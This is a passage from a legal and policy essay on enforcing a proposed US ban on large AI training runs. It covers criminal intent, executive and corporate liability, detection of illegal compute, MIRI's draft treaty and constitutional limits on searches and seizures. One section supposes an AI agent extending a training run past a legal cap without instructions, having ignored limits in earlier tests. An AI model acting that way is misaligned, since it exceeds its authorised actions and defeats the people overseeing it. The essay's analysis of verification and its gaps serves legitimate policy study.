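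The Court had been stricter in *United States v. Freed* (1971), which concerned unregistered hand grenades. Freed knew he had grenades, and the government didn't have to prove he knew they were unregistered. The Court explained in *Staples* that people would hardly be surprised to learn that possessing grenades is not innocent. The two decisions are consistent because Freed knew what made his property dangerous, whereas the defendant in *Staples* said he did not.

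A prosecutor would compare a large training run to the grenades. Few organisations can afford a run of 10^25 operations, and those organisations know that governments take an interest. The defence would compare it to the rifle in *Staples*, since training neural networks is common and lawful, and only a count of operations distinguishes a run of 1.01 × 10^25 from one of 9.9 × 10^24. If the statute specified no mental element and carried a maximum sentence of 20 years, twice the maximum in *Staples*, I would expect the defence to win. But the Court also said that Congress may explicitly remove the knowledge requirement. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act specifies recklessness, so judges would not have to infer the mental element.

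English courts have been stricter about guns. In *R v Howells* (1977), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who honestly believed his revolver was an antique exempt from licensing, when it was in fact a modern copy.

Knowledge is harder to prove if the offence depends on a model's abilities. According to Roll Call, the bill's warning signs include the capacity to deceive humans. The Court observed in *Staples* that an owner who fires an automatic weapon will immediately discover what it is. A developer may likewise discover a model's abilities only by testing it, so a rule that punishes only those who know would give companies a reason not to test. American courts partly prevent this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the accused must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming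 it. A separate duty to test would be easier to enforce, because the prosecutor would only have to show that the company had not run the tests.

The prosecution may need to prove less about what a defendant knew if he was already knowingly committing a crime. The D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, kept its earlier rule that a defendant can receive the higher sentence for using a machine gun in a violent crime if he knew he was using a firearm, even if he didn't know it was a machine gun. The defendant in that case was a bank robber who faced a 30-year minimum. A training ban might similarly set a higher sentence for runs above 10^26 operations. Someone who knowingly trained above 10^25 without a permit could then receive the higher sentence even if he thought he had stopped at 5 × 10^25.

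Ignorance of the law is usually no defence, so the engineer could not avoid conviction by saying she had never heard of the cap. A mistake about the permit, however, could be a defence. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court required proof that a man accused of misusing food stamps knew that his possession of them was unauthorised. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), it required similar proof against doctors accused of prescribing drugs without authority. If the law on training required knowledge, an employee whose manager had shown her a forged permit would have a good defence under these cases. Under *Freed*, a court might still convict her if it saw the permit as a registration detail and the training itself as obviously dangerous.

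### The four people in the case

Suppose the engineer wrote to a colleague on day 19, "This might take us over the limit, I'll check later," but never checked. The chief executive knew the planned total and the cap, and approved the extra rental along with a pile of other invoices without asking what it was for. The cloud provider's system renewed the rental automatically. One volunteer had read the planned total on the project's website and left her computer running.

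| | If the law requires knowledge | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| Chief executive | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Cloud provider | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Volunteer | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The engineer's message shows that she saw the risk, which is enough for recklessness. It doesn't show that she was practically certain, and forgetting to check is different from arranging not to find out. If she saw on day 24 that the total had passed 10^25 and let the run continue, she would be guilty under either rule.

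The chief executive was careless, but an invoice for chips does not mention operations. The case against him would be much stronger if the engineer had copied him into her message.

The cloud provider didn't train the model, so a prosecutor would have to show that it helped someone else commit the crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court said that a helper must intend to assist the crime and must know about it early enough to withdraw. The provider could have calculated the most operations its chips might have performed, but no one there did, and the customer might have been running a model for users instead of training one. The law could make reckless supply of computing power a separate offence, and providers would then need to check large rentals.

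Older cases on suppliers suggest how knowing about a customer's crime might affect a provider's liability. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that sellers of sugar and yeast did not join a bootleggers' conspiracy merely by knowing that the buyers made illegal spirits. But in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. It stressed that morphine was a restricted drug, while sugar was an ordinary product. Rented chips are currently closer to sugar, but they would be more like morphine if the law restricted large clusters.

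The volunteer's contribution was tiny, since even the best consumer graphics card of 2023 would supply less than one ten-thousandth of this run's computation in 25 days. The small size of her contribution wouldn't excuse her if she had watched a public counter pass 10^25 and kept helping, but on these facts she had no reason to suspect anything.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would treat these people differently even if they were equally reckless. Tom's Guide reports that prison could apply to certain company decision-makers and to "unaffiliated individuals". HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that employees who are not decision-makers would instead face a 10-year ban from the industry. A volunteer who ignored the counter could go to prison for up to 20 years, while the engineer who extended the run might only face the ban. The drafters presumably wanted to cover people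 who train dangerous models on their own. They could avoid this result by excluding minor helpers.

### Can an executive be guilty without knowing?

The chief executive could be convicted under the rule in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about them, but found more on a later visit. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him of five food safety offences, and he paid fines totalling $250.

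The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The prosecution had to show that Park had the authority and responsibility to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. It did not have to show that he took part in it or knew about it. An executive can argue in defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but the start-up's chief executive could have rejected the invoice or required his approval for any extension.

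Courts have sent executives to prison under this rule, though only briefly. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose egg company had caused a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors had not claimed that the DeCosters knew the eggs were contaminated. Those sentences and Park's fine were for misdemeanours, so they give little support for a 20-year sentence without proof of recklessness.

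A *Park* rule would encourage executives to install automatic limits and read reports. It could also encourage them to sign any document that would prove they tried, and it would punish the head of a large company for a mistake made by someone several levels below. It would be better used for a minor offence of failing to supervise a training run near the cap, with long sentences reserved for executives who knew of the danger.

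### When does preparing a run become a crime?

The cap would not protect anyone if the police had to wait until a model exceeded it. Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so Congress must write attempts into each offence, as the sponsors of the 2026 bill say they have done. American courts generally require that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a "substantial step" towards it. Ordering chips would rarely be enough, because they have many lawful uses. Reserving 10,000 of them for 84 days, preparing 15 trillion tokens and configuring a model with 400 billion parameters would be much stronger evidence.

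An inspector who found that run on day ten could therefore have a case for attempt, even if the main offence were exceeding the cap. He would not have that case against the start-up's engineer on day 20, because she did not intend to exceed it. Recklessness may be enough for the completed offence but is not normally enough for an attempt.

Attempts to build superintelligence are harder to judge, because nobody knows which steps would work. Under American law, people can usually be guilty of an attempt even if facts they didn't know made success impossible. A well-funded laboratory could therefore be guilty even if its method would never have produced superintelligence. A student who announces the same goal and trains a small model on a laptop would probably not be guilty, because her work is hardly a substantial step towards it.

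English law intervenes later, because the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), a teacher had found a man in a school lavatory block, and his bag contained a knife, rope and tape. He had not approached any pupil, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction. By that standard, reserving the cluster might still be preparation, and police could be sure of a case only once the training run had begun.

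Conspiracy covers even earlier conduct. The general federal offence requires an agreement to commit a crime and one act by any member to advance it, and that act can be lawful. If two directors agree to train a 400-billion-parameter model without a permit and one of them emails a chip supplier, both could face up to five years in prison. This would let investigators act before any training begins, but their evidence might consist mostly of talk. Prosecutors would need to distinguish an agreement to break the law from a meeting about what the company would do if the cap were lifted, which is not a conspiracy.

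### Dissolving a company

A company could be guilty even if its chief executive was not. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and partly for the company's benefit. The engineer's recklessness would therefore count as the start-up's. Under the 2026 bill, the start-up could face the "corporate death penalty" for a training run 7 per cent over the limit.

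American courts have closed companies before. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of the North River Sugar Refining Company, which had joined an illegal monopoly. The federal racketeering law allows judges to dissolve an enterprise if they protect the rights of innocent people. Since 1992 regulators have been able to revoke the charter of a national bank convicted of money laundering. These examples mostly concern serious or repeated wrongdoing, and judges are cautious even then. In 2022 a New York judge refused to let the state seek to dissolve the National Rifle Association over alleged misuse of its money, because other remedies could address the harm.

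Dissolution also leaves little room for correcting mistakes. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstruction in 2002, after its staff had destroyed documents about the energy company Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees left. Almost nothing remained of it by 2005, when the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. An AI law could reduce this danger by postponing dissolution until all appeals had ended, while a court kept the company's chips switched off.

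### Models that were legal when made

The US Constitution would protect anyone who trained a model before a new ban, or before a cap was lowered, from being punished for that training. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule. But a legislature can usually forbid people to keep the weights after the law takes effect, because keeping them is a new act each day.

In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could seize liquor a man had lawfully bought for use at home before the state banned possession. The Court reasoned that the law applied to his continued possession, not to the original purchase. The same reasoning would let Congress ban possession of existing models with dangerous abilities, although owners would need time to delete them. When the federal government banned bump stocks, devices that help a rifle fire rapidly, it gave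 owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court later struck down that ban for a different reason, that the devices did not meet the legal definition of a machine gun.

Some owners would not know they had anything to delete. A person might have downloaded a model years earlier and forgotten the backup. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the police as a former offender, because she did not know of the duty and nothing would have prompted her to ask about it. The owner of a forgotten backup could make the same argument, but a company with its own lawyers could not.

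A falling threshold would raise the issue repeatedly. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the new department's secretary would adjust the 10^25 figure each year, and that nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered model during the pause. The start-up's original plan of 8 × 10^24 operations might produce a model that was legal when trained but covered a year later. Prosecutors could then prosecute the next round of fine-tuning, though not the original training. The company would need clear notice of the change before its engineers continued work that had been lawful the week before.

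### What if an AI agent extends the run?

An AI agent could also have extended the run without instructions. Prosecutors could not charge the agent, because American criminal law punishes people and organisations. A person who told it to exceed the cap would be as guilty as if she had typed the command herself. If nobody told it to, the case would depend on what the staff knew when they gave it control of the chips. They would probably be reckless if the agent had ignored limits in earlier tests and they had not restricted its access. If it had always obeyed, a jury might find them negligent at most, unless someone noticed the extension and let it continue.

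The 2026 bill would ban systems that can automate AI research, so a company could violate it by having such an agent, even if the agent never started a training run. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused was reckless about what the agent could do, but not that anyone foresaw a particular run.

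## How would illegal training be found?

Investigators could use a company's logs to prove how many operations a training run took, but only if they already knew about the run. If nobody had reported it, investigators would have to look for its chips, its building and electricity supply, or people who had worked on it. A run far above the legal limit would be much easier to find than one just over it.

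### How many chips does an illegal run need?

An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, which is 40 per cent of its peak speed. (The earlier examples assumed half.) At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 290,000 chip-days:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations a second × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 290,000

A company could do this with 2,900 chips in 100 days, or with 290 chips in 1,000 days. Both numbers are tiny by leading companies' standards. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the research group Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s.

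The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, proposes much lower limits in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 would have to report it and get approval first. Existing models could have up to 10^23 operations of further training.

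| Limit | Operations | Chip-days | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill's threshold for the pause | 10^25 | 290,000 | 2,900 |
| MIRI draft: cap on training | 10^24 | 29,000 | 290 |
| MIRI draft: cap on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 2,900 | 29 |
| MIRI draft: reporting and approval | 10^22 | 290 | 3 |

The 290 chips would fill about 36 ordinary eight-chip servers, which could fit in one room. MIRI's own estimates are even less reassuring, because they assume developers use a less precise number format in which an H100 works twice as fast. At half the peak speed for that format, 290 chips would reach the cap in about 40 days.

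### Sales records and cloud rentals

AI chips are easiest to track at the factory. According to the draft agreement, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Scher, one of the drafters, guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips. Officials could register each chip as it left the factory and require its owners to report later sales.

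Such a register would show who could carry out a large run. At 2025 prices, 2,900 H100s would cost about $90 million, so there would be few buyers to check. But the register would miss smuggled chips, as well as chips sold before it began unless their owners declared them. The draft's authors think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 34 simultaneous runs of 10^25 operations. Manufacturers and dealers already keep sales records, and the United States controls exports of advanced chips, but a general register of domestic owners would be new.

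If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows how many it rented and for how long, so the provider can calculate the most operations the developer could have performed. For the start-up that rented 10,000 H100s for 25 days, that maximum is 2.1 × 10^25, about twice what it used. Its original 19-day plan was legal, but the same calculation gives 1.6 × 10^25, so the provider would have reported that too. Such reports would include many innocent customers, and officials would need further evidence to identify the guilty ones. The reports would also miss companies that own their chips, and a customer who used several providers might not be reported by any of them.

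The US government has tried to introduce reporting of this kind. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs by them. That rule had not taken effect when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

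### Satellites, electricity and inspectors

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding them through news reports, company statements, building permits and commercial satellite images. Its researchers look for outdoor cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They estimate how much power the computers use from the number and type of cooling units, then use that figure to estimate the number of chips. They expect about 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. They have also made larger mistakes, such as calculating an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they had misidentified its cooling equipment.

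Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. An intelligence agency with better satellites and informants should do better. But much of the capacity Epoch AI misses may be in sites below 100 megawatts, which could easily hold an illegal run. An H100 uses 700 watts, so with Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling and other equipment, 2,900 of them would need only 4 or 5 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 60,000 H100s and reach 10^25 operations in five days.

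According to the draft agreement, intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, may or may not be able to find one with 1,000, and could find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100. The 2,900-chip run is therefore near the limit of what a satellite search could find, and a 290-chip run is probably beyond it.

Electricity records would also reveal large sites more easily than small ones. Utilities already measure their customers' use, and a site that draws as much power as a small city needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Aluminium smelters use similar amounts of power, so the draft suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure that none had become a secret data centre. But many ordinary businesses use 5 megawatts, so a data centre of that size would be harder to identify from its power use.

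An inspector inside a data centre would recognise it immediately and could count the chips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, but Congress has created no equivalent for AI data centres. Even a resident inspector would need a way to tell what the chips were doing.

### What are the chips computing?

The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one. Scher describes three ways to tell which the chips are doing, all still at an early stage of research.

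One proposal is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group works on different data, and then the groups exchange their changes to the model's weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a full set of changes, at two bytes per number, is 140 gigabytes and would take about 45 seconds to send at 25 gigabits a second. Since a large run may update the weights every few seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. An answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes, so ordinary use could continue. The limit would become less reliable if researchers found ways to train one model across distant groups of chips with much less communication.

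Inspectors could also check the owner's records by repeating some of the computation. The owner would declare everything the chips had done and save enough information for someone else to run it again. If a record had 1,000 parts and 5 per cent of them were false, inspectors who repeated 60 parts chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false part (1 − 0.95^60). This method would not detect training on chips that the owner had not declared.

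The most convenient method would be for chips to report their own work or stop when they lacked permission, as Aguirre proposed. But present chips are probably not secure enough to prevent a government that owns them from cheating. The draft relies on a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that sufficiently secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, although weaker ones could be ready within months. Manufacturers would then need more time to build them into new chips or add them to old ones.

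Engineers are also studying devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya treats encrypted traffic as a challenge for this method and notes that checks can focus on large clusters because they are hard to hide.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can report an illegal training run that satellites would miss, and can tell prosecutors what the managers knew. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470 contributors, and a data centre needs builders, electricians and suppliers. A small team that believes in its project is much less likely to produce a whistleblower.

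California's AI law already protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and the European Union extends its general whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. Under a criminal ban, however, an engineer who reported a training run might be confessing to a crime. Legislators could reduce this problem by promising immunity to employees who report early.

The draft agreement would go further than either law. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and confidentiality agreements could not be used to silence them. Its drafters also considered paying whistleblowers, but worried that states might see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

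### What the 2026 bills would add

Some bills now before Congress would give officials new access to models or information about data centres. Sanders's two bills would use inspections, subpoenas and monitoring. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed two narrower measures in July 2026, which the law firm King & Spalding describes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

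Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model for testing at least 21 days before releasing it commercially. They would have to hand over the weights and the software needed to run them, and enter the model in a public register. A company that refused access could be fined at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed on the market without the agency's guidance. Such testing is currently voluntary under an executive order of June 2026.

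The Act would reveal little about illegal training. It applies when a company is about to sell a model, so a developer that kept its model for internal use might never have to report it. The agency also could not block a release or compel the company to fix a problem. But it could learn what a finished model can do, which would help officials decide whether to lower a cap.

Warner's data-centre bill would be more useful to investigators. Any data centre with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it is used for AI, would have to report its electricity and water use, backup generators and other details each year, and the government would publish the reports. Fines would reach $50,000 a day for negligent failures and $100,000 a day for knowing ones. King & Spalding points out that the bill does not specify which federal body would collect them.

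A site just below 25 megawatts could hold about 15,000 H100s, which could reach 10^25 operations in 19 days and MIRI's cap in two days. A bill meant to detect illegal training would need a lower threshold and would have to cover chips as well as electricity. Warner's bills, like Sanders's, will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

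An American law would not let inspectors into data centres in China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the conference version of MIRI's proposal, estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only those two countries stopped, another might catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two governments to lead a coalition that nearly every other country would join.

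Under the 15-article draft, members would promise not to build superintelligence, defined as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. Any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build it. Governments could accept that rule among themselves, but an American criminal law could not copy it or the European presumption.

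An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would decide unanimously. A technical body under it would keep the registers, set the counting rules and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The cap of 10^24 operations is low enough to forbid every large run discussed so far. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens could have only about 11 billion parameters. Developers planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to show the technical body their code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could accept only training methods on an official list. The technical body could then examine the model during training and order a pause. It could also make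 exceptions, even to the cap, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could keep using older models of any size.

To enforce these limits, members would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chip factories would also have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse sales to countries outside the coalition.

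The authors set out a schedule for finding existing clusters. Its deadlines are close to the time each cluster would need to reach the cap, on the authors' faster assumption about chip speed:

| Size of cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registering such clusters | Usefulness of satellites to foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
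| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Limited |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

If everything went to plan, inspectors would therefore find most clusters shortly before the clusters could be used to break the rule. But the schedule leaves almost no room for delay, and it conflicts with the draft itself, which gives governments 120 days to register all clusters above the limit, including the small ones that the authors expect to take two years.

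A member that suspected cheating could request an inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so as long as China and the United States were its members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies, satellites and informants, which the draft encourages.

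Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, carry out a narrow cyber or military attack on the facility. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not pursue superintelligence afterwards.

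### Restrictions on research

A cap on operations would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train more capable models with fewer operations. The draft would therefore restrict research that significantly improves the training of general-purpose models or makes it much cheaper. It would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips, new ways to manufacture them, and methods of training outside monitored facilities. The technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

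Each country would need an agency to enforce these rules, and laws to punish people who break them. The draft sets no sentences, but its commentary says penalties may need to be severe. A footnote suggests governments could explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Whether a constitution would allow such limits on science is a separate question.

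Inspectors would have far less to look for when searching for restricted research than when searching for chips, because a researcher with a new idea may need only an ordinary computer. They could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where those people work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies have an estimated 5,000 or so technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

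### What the authors cannot verify

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. It expects intelligence agencies to notice large secret research programmes, but says they might miss a few researchers using common hardware. It also says it is unclear how hard it would be to check what existing models are used for. That matters little if those models cannot do much to advance AI research, as the paper held in August 2025, but it matters a great deal if they can, as Sanders and Casar claim.

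Some critics doubt that governments could find the chips already in circulation, and question whether they should try, since new production will soon be much larger. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The reply is sound, but it makes the estimate of up to 1 million smuggled H100s more troubling.

Others think the draft is too permissive because it lets monitored data centres keep operating, and a government that seized one could start training at once. With 10,000 H100s, it would pass the cap in little more than a day, while the draft gives a country five days to answer a complaint. The coalition might still have time to respond, because passing the cap is far from building superintelligence. The drafters concede that destroying the chips and their factories could delay such an attempt by a decade or more. They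 chose to keep both so that people wouldn't lose the benefits of existing AI, and they trust that close monitoring and a credible threat of force would be enough.

The 16-chip limit can also seem absurdly strict, since a cluster of that size would need centuries to match the largest training runs of 2025. The authors answer that nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model requires, and that the same number of operations will produce better models by the time any agreement takes effect. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign one, so they propose starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack power grids, followed by advance notice of large training runs.

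The monitoring of researchers and computers that Scher and colleagues propose could also help an authoritarian government. They acknowledge this, but consider it a smaller danger than letting a company build superintelligence, which might put between one and ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

Improvements in efficiency are the hardest problem for the whole scheme because each one means inspectors must watch for smaller clusters. If efficiency triples every year, the rate the authors cite, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would be over the limit. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which the authors think would be wrong even if it were possible. Their system for tracking chips therefore depends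 on the ban on research, and Scher calls verifying that ban one of the plan's weak points.

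## Would enforcement violate privacy and property rights?

Under a criminal ban, searching a spare bedroom for eight chips would be much harder to defend in court than inspecting a large data centre, which would raise few constitutional difficulties. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and protects homes more strongly than businesses. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to incriminate themselves, and requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use.

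### Inspecting a data centre

Inspections to check compliance with regulations are administrative searches, which follow looser rules than criminal searches. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant had refused to let a housing inspector into his home. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but not evidence of a violation at that address. A judge could approve the visit under a reasonable general plan, based on factors such as the type of building or the time since the last inspection. On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied this rule to a locked commercial warehouse.

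An AI law could therefore schedule a visit every three months to each site with at least 2,900 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 operations in 100 days. A judge could issue warrants based on that schedule without any suspicion of a crime. The Court also said in *See* that it did not question licensing schemes that require an inspection before a company sells a product. Similarly, Tom's Guide reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let the new department inspect powerful models before their release.

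In a few closely regulated industries, inspectors need no warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts. It required a substantial government interest, a need for warrantless inspections, and a law that limits when, where and what inspectors may search. The government could argue that it needs warrantless inspections because an AI company might stop a training run and delete its logs within minutes. But a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company, so requiring one would not alert the company before the search.

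The Court also said in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Judges might accept large-scale AI training as a fifth industry, but probably not data centres in general, which also host email and company files. Prosecutors would be safer with a warrant, since a court can exclude evidence from an unlawful search.

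### Obtaining a cloud customer's records

The rule in *Patel* required Los Angeles hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck it down because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral person review a demand before they faced punishment.

A cloud provider could object in the same way if an officer demanded its rental logs on the spot. A subpoena that the provider can challenge in court would usually avoid the problem. The data-centre moratorium bill in the U.S. Senate relies partly on subpoenas and would let the Secretary of Energy require written answers. According to King & Spalding, Warner's Secure AI Act would require the Attorney General to give a company notice and seven days to comply before starting enforcement. The company could use that week to go to court, although the bill provides no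 procedure for disputes about test results.

The customer has a weaker claim than the provider. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), a man suspected of running an illegal distillery could not object when investigators obtained his bank records, because the records belonged to the bank. The Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that investigators needed a warrant to obtain 127 days of location records from a suspect's mobile phone company, because the records revealed so much about his private life and his phone had created them automatically. The Court said it was not questioning the rule for ordinary business records.

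The start-up that rented 10,000 H100s would probably lose under *Carpenter*, since an invoice for chips and hours contains little about anyone's private life. The code, training data and conversations stored on those machines deserve more protection. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails held by an internet provider. Investigators should therefore start with the rental totals and seek a warrant for the stored data only if the totals and other evidence suggest an illegal training run.

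### Making people report themselves

A law that requires registration can force people to confess to a crime. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), prosecutors charged a man with possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The law required registration mainly from people who had obtained such guns illegally, so he would have admitted a crime by registering. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Congress then put the duty to register on makers and sellers, and barred prosecutors from using the information against them for past offences. The Court upheld the new version in *Freed*, the hand-grenade case.

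A law that banned unlicensed training and ordered everyone who had already broken the ban to register would force them to incriminate themselves. Developers could safely report a planned run because they could still apply for a permit or make the run smaller. Registering existing models would be more difficult if the law also banned possession. Congress could require owners to register before the ban began, or promise that their reports would not be used against them.

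The government can also demand records that the law requires a business to keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit seller had to produce sales records required under wartime price controls, even though they helped to convict him. Under later cases, this required-records rule applies if the law is mainly regulatory, businesses usually keep such records, and the records have some public character. Training logs would qualify more easily under a law covering all large developers than under one aimed only at people suspected of crimes.

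Companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. An employee who holds company records must hand them over even if they incriminate him, as the Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). *Haynes* would therefore help a person who trained a model alone, but not OpenAI or Google.

### Searching a home

Eight H100s at home would need about 99 years to perform 10^25 operations, but under MIRI's draft treaty the same server would reach the reporting threshold in 36 days and the cap on further training in about a year. A ban on possessing model weights could bring the police to private homes even sooner, because the weights fit on an ordinary disk.

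The police could not use a *Camara* warrant to search every house in a street for illegal models. The Court allowed such warrants partly because housing inspections did not aim to find evidence of crime. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), a case about a search of a burnt house for signs of arson, it said that investigators looking mainly for evidence of crime need a criminal warrant. To get one, they must show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe they will find the evidence in the place they want to search.

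Police would have trouble gathering evidence of illegal training from outside a home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had used a thermal camera to detect heat from the lamps a man was using to grow cannabis in his house. The Supreme Court held that the scan was a search and presumptively required a warrant. Eight H100s use 5.6 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so a similar scan might find them, but the police would need a warrant first.

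Electricity records have some protection too. In a 2018 case about smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, a federal appeals court held that collecting household readings every 15 minutes was a search. It found the search reasonable because the city was managing its electricity supply, not looking for criminals. The readings would also be weak evidence for the police, since many home car chargers draw more than 5.6 kilowatts. Constant use would be more suspicious, but it could have another explanation.

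### Seizing chips

If Congress ordered owners to surrender lawfully bought chips for public use, the government would have to pay for them. The Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the duty to pay for physically taking property covers movable goods as well as land. The case concerned federal rules that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 per cent in one year. At 2025 prices, the government would owe about $90 million for 2,900 H100s.

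Owners have a much weaker claim to compensation if a law only restricts how they use their property. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court found no taking when the city refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Court considered the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor and the character of the government's action. A compute cap would leave owners free to sell their chips, run existing models or train smaller ones, so they would probably get no compensation. MIRI's draft is harder to judge, because owners would have to move their chips into a monitored facility but could still use them remotely.

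The main exception comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had bought two beachfront plots before the state banned building on them. The Court held that a rule depriving land of all economic value is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. It added that owners of movable goods should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. Chip owners would therefore have a weaker claim under *Lucas* than landowners, even if a ban destroyed the market for chips.

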